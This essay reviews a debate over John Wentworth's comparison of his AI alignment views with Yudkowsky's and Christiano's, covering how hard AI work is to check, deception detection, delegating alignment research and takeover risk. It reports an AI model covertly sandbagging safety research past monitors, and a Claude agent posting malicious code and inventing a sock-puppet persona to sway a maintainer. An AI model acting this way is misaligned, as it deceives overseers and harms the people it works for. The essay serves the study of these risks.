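Suppose each worker independently succeeds 99% of the time. The project then succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and fails with probability of about 63%. Before the launch, the chance that Wentworth made a mistake was 1%. After a failure, it is 0.01 / 0.63, or about 1.6%. The company knows that something went wrong but has learned almost nothing about whose fault it was, and finding out might be a large project in itself.

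The company could reduce the problem by designing a product that tolerates mistakes, as one commenter suggested for software. If the project could survive any three errors, it would succeed about 98% of the time. That calculation assumes the workers make their mistakes independently, which would not be true of AI systems that shared a flaw or were all trying to deceive their overseers.

### One property that nobody can check

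Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's at the Alignment Research Center, accused Wentworth of switching between the claim that *some* properties are hard to check and the bolder claim that most or all of the important ones are. In Xu's view, the first is easy to defend, but Wentworth seemed to rely on the second.

Wentworth said he did not need the bold claim, because people cannot safely delegate aligning an AI system if their survival depends on even one property of it that they cannot check. The possible examples he suggested include whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it is building another AI of its own, and whether it will apply concepts such as "human" and "dead" as people would in new situations. The last of these is part of his disagreements with both Christiano and Yudkowsky. He added that hard-to-check properties will tend to be the main bottleneck in any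 problem, because people can outsource the rest.

Xu replied that deception takes many forms and that developers can check for some of them. Another participant wondered whether selecting against those forms would remove deceptive systems in general or leave the ones whose deception nobody can detect. This participant guessed that Xu would put the approach's chance of working above 30% and Wentworth below 5%.

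Xu was less optimistic. He thought that current understanding was poor and that the chance of catching everything was "pretty low". But he thought the checks could also be useful in another way. If developers keep finding simple forms of deception, they learn that their training process tends to produce deceptive systems. They can then change the process, or stop using it until they understand it better.

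This is a good answer to Wentworth as long as the detectable and undetectable forms of deception have a common cause, because developers can then learn about the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. But they have to treat what they find as a warning. If they train each detected form away and carry on, they may end up with a system that passes every test and is deceptive in a way the tests don't cover. The other participant doubted that companies would stop, and thought it more likely than not that an AI company would willingly deploy many systems it knew to be deceptive.

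AI systems can also help people check work. A security hole in a program might take an expert weeks to find, but once an AI has pointed it out, a person can usually confirm it quickly. If the AI reports that it found nothing, the result is much harder to interpret, because the AI might have missed something.

### Evidence from AI research in 2026

One commenter thought research tasks often allow quick checks. Tests show whether code runs correctly, and mathematicians can go through a proof line by line. The commenter would have been comfortable overseeing a team of AI systems working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and thought a large part of solving alignment might be similar. An engineer with 45 years of experience hoped this was right but doubted it. Supersonic airliners, zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil had all seemed like good ideas, and their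 problems became clear only after people had built and marketed them.

In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. The commenter was therefore right that people could delegate such a task, even though mathematicians had failed at it for more than 160 years. But mathematicians already agreed on exactly what a proof had to establish, whereas nobody has yet written down a statement whose proof would show that an AI system is safe.

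Wentworth had argued that a customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor can't easily check that it does what they want and has no security holes. Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program has some property, was supposed to make this possible, but he thought that stating the property precisely would take at least as much work as writing the code. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, work that used to take experts years.

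That is progress on Wentworth's example, and it would help protect the computers on which AI systems run. But the proofs cover narrow properties, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a certain size, and don't establish that a program does what its users want. The same method would also be hard to apply to an AI's goals. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the numbers that make up a trained model as "completely intractable to reason about", and emphasises the gap between a formal specification and the real world.

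Much alignment research has no formal goal. OpenAI's report on research acceleration estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. People can evidently delegate a growing amount of ordinary research. But tasks this short are easy for a colleague to look over, and a completion rate doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers missed. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI also found that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. Wentworth's concern therefore already applies to the kind of work Christiano hoped to delegate, though OpenAI did eventually discover the problem.

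## Does one difference explain each disagreement?

Wentworth changed one belief in his own model and arrived at something like Yudkowsky's conclusions, then changed a different one and arrived at something like Christiano's. If each disagreement comes from only one belief, changing that belief in the other person's model should remove it. Yudkowsky should become about as hopeful as Wentworth if he accepts that AI systems will share human concepts, and Christiano should stop relying on delegation if he accepts that good work is hard to check. If either would still keep a major conclusion, that conclusion must rest on something else, and Wentworth has not found the whole disagreement.

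### Pointing an AI at a goal

In his reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky guessed that "more of the disagreement lies" in an entirely separate doubt about machine learning. He doubts whether it can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if the AI has a manageable translation of what they want.

Suppose a hospital trains an AI to protect patients' privacy, and the AI already understands privacy as well as any nurse. Reviewers reward it when its answers seem discreet. Training could give it the goal of protecting patients' privacy or the goal of seeming discreet to reviewers, and either goal would earn the same rewards.

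Wentworth replied that he and Yudkowsky probably didn't disagree much about this, because he didn't expect such training to work reliably either. He thought he did disagree about it with many other researchers, such as Quintin Pope, who was more optimistic. Wentworth placed his hopes in other methods. He gave "retargeting the search" as an example but had no particular method in mind, because he expected roughly one more advance as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, before AI became capable enough to take off.

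The idea is that a capable AI may contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for plans that achieve it. A satnav works this way, and a driver can change the destination without rebuilding the route finder. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find the AI's search process, the place where it stores its goal, and its internal concept of what they want. They would then replace the goal with that concept. The method works only if the AI has a usable version of the human concept, which is one reason natural abstraction matters so much to Wentworth.

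It also needs a search process that is separate from its goal. One commenter instead expected AI systems to be "a mess of lots of patched-together optimization patterns". A system like that would have no separate goal for anyone to change.

So Wentworth and Yudkowsky can agree about training and still disagree about whether anyone will find a better method in time. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about that too. In an August 2026 debate (transcribed in *Transcript*, gustaf 2026), he told the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving that he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence.

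Suppose a good outcome requires both that human concepts translate and that somebody finds a way to aim an AI at them. Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right about concepts, which is the basis for the rough 85% below. The other figures are invented.

| | Concepts translate | If so, somebody can aim an AI at them | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | 85% | 50% | about 43% |
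| Wentworth with Yudkowsky's view of concepts | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Yudkowsky | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Yudkowsky with Wentworth's view of concepts | 85% | 10% | 8.5% |

Wentworth would be practically as pessimistic as Yudkowsky if he adopted Yudkowsky's view of concepts, but Yudkowsky would still put the chance of disaster above 90% if he adopted Wentworth's. A commenter similarly estimated that people at Yudkowsky's institute put the probability of doom at "90+%" even if natural abstraction holds. According to the commenter, they don't expect anyone to work out how to use the shared concepts before AI companies kill everyone by tinkering blindly.

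Wentworth partly concedes the point in a parenthesis, where he says that Yudkowsky expects people to die of easier problems before translation becomes the obstacle. He also doesn't think shared concepts are enough. When a reader asked why he wasn't really optimistic, given that he mostly believes in natural abstraction, he referred them to his older essay, *Alignment By Default*.

### The portrait of Yudkowsky

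Other readers thought Wentworth had misdescribed Yudkowsky's worry. One pointed to a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, and found it hard to imagine Yudkowsky saying that an AI wouldn't know what people want. Another wrote that the problem is making the AI care, but later told readers to ignore that remark and see a different comment.

This objection misses part of Wentworth's argument. His imaginary AI that thinks in quantum fields knows what people want, and lacks only a compact concept of it that anyone could use to give the AI a goal.

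Another commenter doubted that understanding people would be enough to determine what they want. A thermostat behaves the same whether its owner thinks it wants 20°C at its sensor, in the room or across the whole world. The owner can use it without choosing between these descriptions, and a superintelligence might see people the same way. Someone replied that humans differ from thermostats because there are facts about which hypothetical situations would satisfy their goals. But people often act against their stated goals, and an AI would have to decide which of those actions were mistakes.

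The commenter who gave the 90% figure thought Yudkowsky's institute was mainly concerned with alien *thinking*. An AI might have a recognisable picture of the world while its planning, motivation and habits of thought were unlike any human's. Researchers might find its concept of human flourishing and still not know whether the AI was planning to bring flourishing about, revising the concept or doing nothing with it. The commenter suspected that Wentworth had described the dispute in terms of natural abstraction because that idea is central to his work. Wentworth had warned readers that he would use his own frames, but a difference he considers central may still be minor to Yudkowsky.

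A former researcher at the institute remembered the positions as almost the opposite of those in the post. The researcher had thought that identifying human concepts inside an AI was hard and absolutely critical, while Yudkowsky seemed to expect that ordinary AI development would probably solve the problem. Yudkowsky reasoned that carbon atoms in a diamond were a stable concept and that "you don't forget how to ride a bike". The researcher didn't know whether Yudkowsky had since changed his mind. Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might be optimistic about diamonds but not about kindness, which would fit his later view that reflective concepts are least likely to match.

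Wentworth's portrait of Yudkowsky did have a good source, item 33 of the 2022 list. Yudkowsky's reply was much milder, so one reader suggested that the big delta might be between Yudkowsky in 2022 and Yudkowsky in 2024. The reader also noted that Yudkowsky was not particularly happy with the list and had not presented his reply as a change of mind.

His institute's later introduction to the subject gives alien concepts less prominence. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, list five key points:

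- AI abilities won't stop at the human level.
- Superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals.
- Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
- Building such an AI would be lethally dangerous.
- A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

Alien concepts are one reason an AI might have the wrong goals, but the argument would also hold if the AI understood people well and its training had given it some other aim.

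### Does Christiano think checking is easy?

Christiano, who had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety while working for the government, did not reply in the thread. His colleague Mark Xu denied that *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* described Christiano's views. Xu said Christiano does not think that checking is generally easy or that delegation is fundamentally sound. As an example, Xu said Christiano is good at hiring because he recognises how hard it is to tell whether someone does their job well.

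Xu knows Christiano's thinking firsthand, so his denial is strong evidence, but he preferred to answer questions about his own views and didn't say where Christiano and Wentworth differ. Another commenter noted that Wentworth and Christiano have both watched alignment researchers argue for years without reaching agreement, so they presumably have similar views of how hard it is for *people* to check such arguments. The commenter suggested that they may disagree mainly about how much will improve when superhuman AI systems do the arguing.

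The participant who debated deceptive AI with Xu also doubted that checking was the main difference, because the two had disagreed more about whether companies would stop after finding a deceptive system.

### Delegation without easy checking

Rohin Shah offered a route to delegation that doesn't depend on checking being easy. He assumes that AI will improve without enormous jumps, that each advance will bring new safety problems, and that safety researchers can't change the pace. At some point there will be AI systems twice as smart as people, and somebody will have to align systems four times as smart. Shah considers two cases:

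- People have aligned the systems that are twice as smart. They will then have better odds if they use those systems for the next round of research.
- People have failed to align them. More research by humans alone was unlikely to save the situation, so little is lost by delegating.

If this is right, Christiano could give up any belief that checking is easy and still favour delegation. Wentworth, by contrast, treats both delegation and gradual progress as consequences of easy checking.

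Shah's argument shows that using AI helpers beats not using them, which is a weaker claim than the one Wentworth says he disputes, because the helpers could improve the odds and still fail most of the time. If people working alone had a 5% chance of aligning the next systems and the helpers raised it to 15%, Shah would be right to use them, but Wentworth's doubts about success would also be justified. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

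The argument also depends on people being unable to slow down. If a developer can wait, failing to align one generation need not be fatal, and knowing which of Shah's two cases applies becomes very valuable. Flawed AI safety research could then do real harm by persuading the developer to go ahead. Shah accepts that the difficulty of checking affects whether to work on slowing AI progress, though he doesn't consider this central.

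There must also be a period when AI systems are useful for alignment research but not yet dangerous. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike's proposal to build AI systems for this research, wrote that the systems must be capable of the work, safe in themselves and aligned well enough to produce useful results, and that developers must build them before anyone builds something more dangerous. Another commenter, under Wentworth's post, doubted that such a period would last long. They expected that by the time an AI could run a research programme by itself, it could probably also deceive its operators or escape from them.

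Wentworth traces his low opinion of large organisations to the difficulty of checking. Shah could imagine reasoning that way in principle, but says his own view comes mostly from observing them, so changing his mind about checking wouldn't change it much. He also acknowledged that he and Christiano might be "fooling ourselves" and that their intuitions might come from a belief that checking is easy.

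This is hard to rule out because Wentworth says only that Christiano considers checking easy "in some sense". A reader who opposed promoting the post complained that the claim could be interpreted in too many ways and that Wentworth hadn't explained why delegation must be hard if checking is. The reader also asked why Wentworth had discussed HCH, a model of delegation that was then eight years old, and ignored Christiano's more recent research. The moderator who had curated the post agreed that a list of specific research or empirical disagreements would have made the post more valuable.

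### What Christiano has said since

Christiano has resumed speaking publicly. He again heads the Alignment Research Center and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened them by warning of a high risk that AI will take over within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

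One of Christiano's reasons bears on Wentworth's portrait. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises the warning from the lectures that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a safety test. When a human maintainer got in its way, it created a second persona, posing as a user of the product, to argue that the code was reasonable. The agent evidently understood how to persuade someone but was pursuing the wrong thing, which is also what worries Yudkowsky about current training.

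Christiano still hopes to delegate the problem of controlling superintelligence to AI systems, which would work out a solution while AI progress is accelerating. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he expects better graders to help for only the next few generations of models, and gives no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. So Wentworth is right that Christiano relies on delegation, but Christiano does so even though he expects the available checks to fail.

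Christiano might have changed his mind since 2024, but Xu rejected the portrait at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also thinks that Christiano's current picture is, apart from the timing, remarkably close to what he might have described in 2016. Christiano's concern about what AI systems are aiming at isn't new either. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that by alignment he meant an AI trying to do what its user wants.

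The forecast of gradual progress is harder to judge. Christiano now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and sees very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth". Progress can be very fast without any sudden jump, so he hasn't necessarily abandoned the view Wentworth attributed to him. But if systems twice as smart as people appeared only weeks before systems four times as smart, Shah's helpers would have little time to help. Christiano wants to create more time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, because a rival who stole them could race ahead while the original developer slowed down for safety.

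### Where the two differences meet

Wentworth connected his two disagreements in the exchange about asking an AI to improve a company in a way people would accept. The commenter expected the AI to produce "a satisfying response", and Wentworth said his differences from Christiano would become more relevant there.

Suppose the AI understands the request exactly as people mean it and proposes a plan that doubles profits. The directors study the plan and approve it without noticing that its maintenance cuts will cause a serious accident in six years. They have accepted a bad plan even though they and the AI share all the concepts they need.

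Alien concepts would make such plans even harder to check, because the directors would also have to rely on the AI's explanations. One commenter expected that an AI with very different concepts could answer people's questions well enough to make them feel they understood it, without giving them any more control over what it did.
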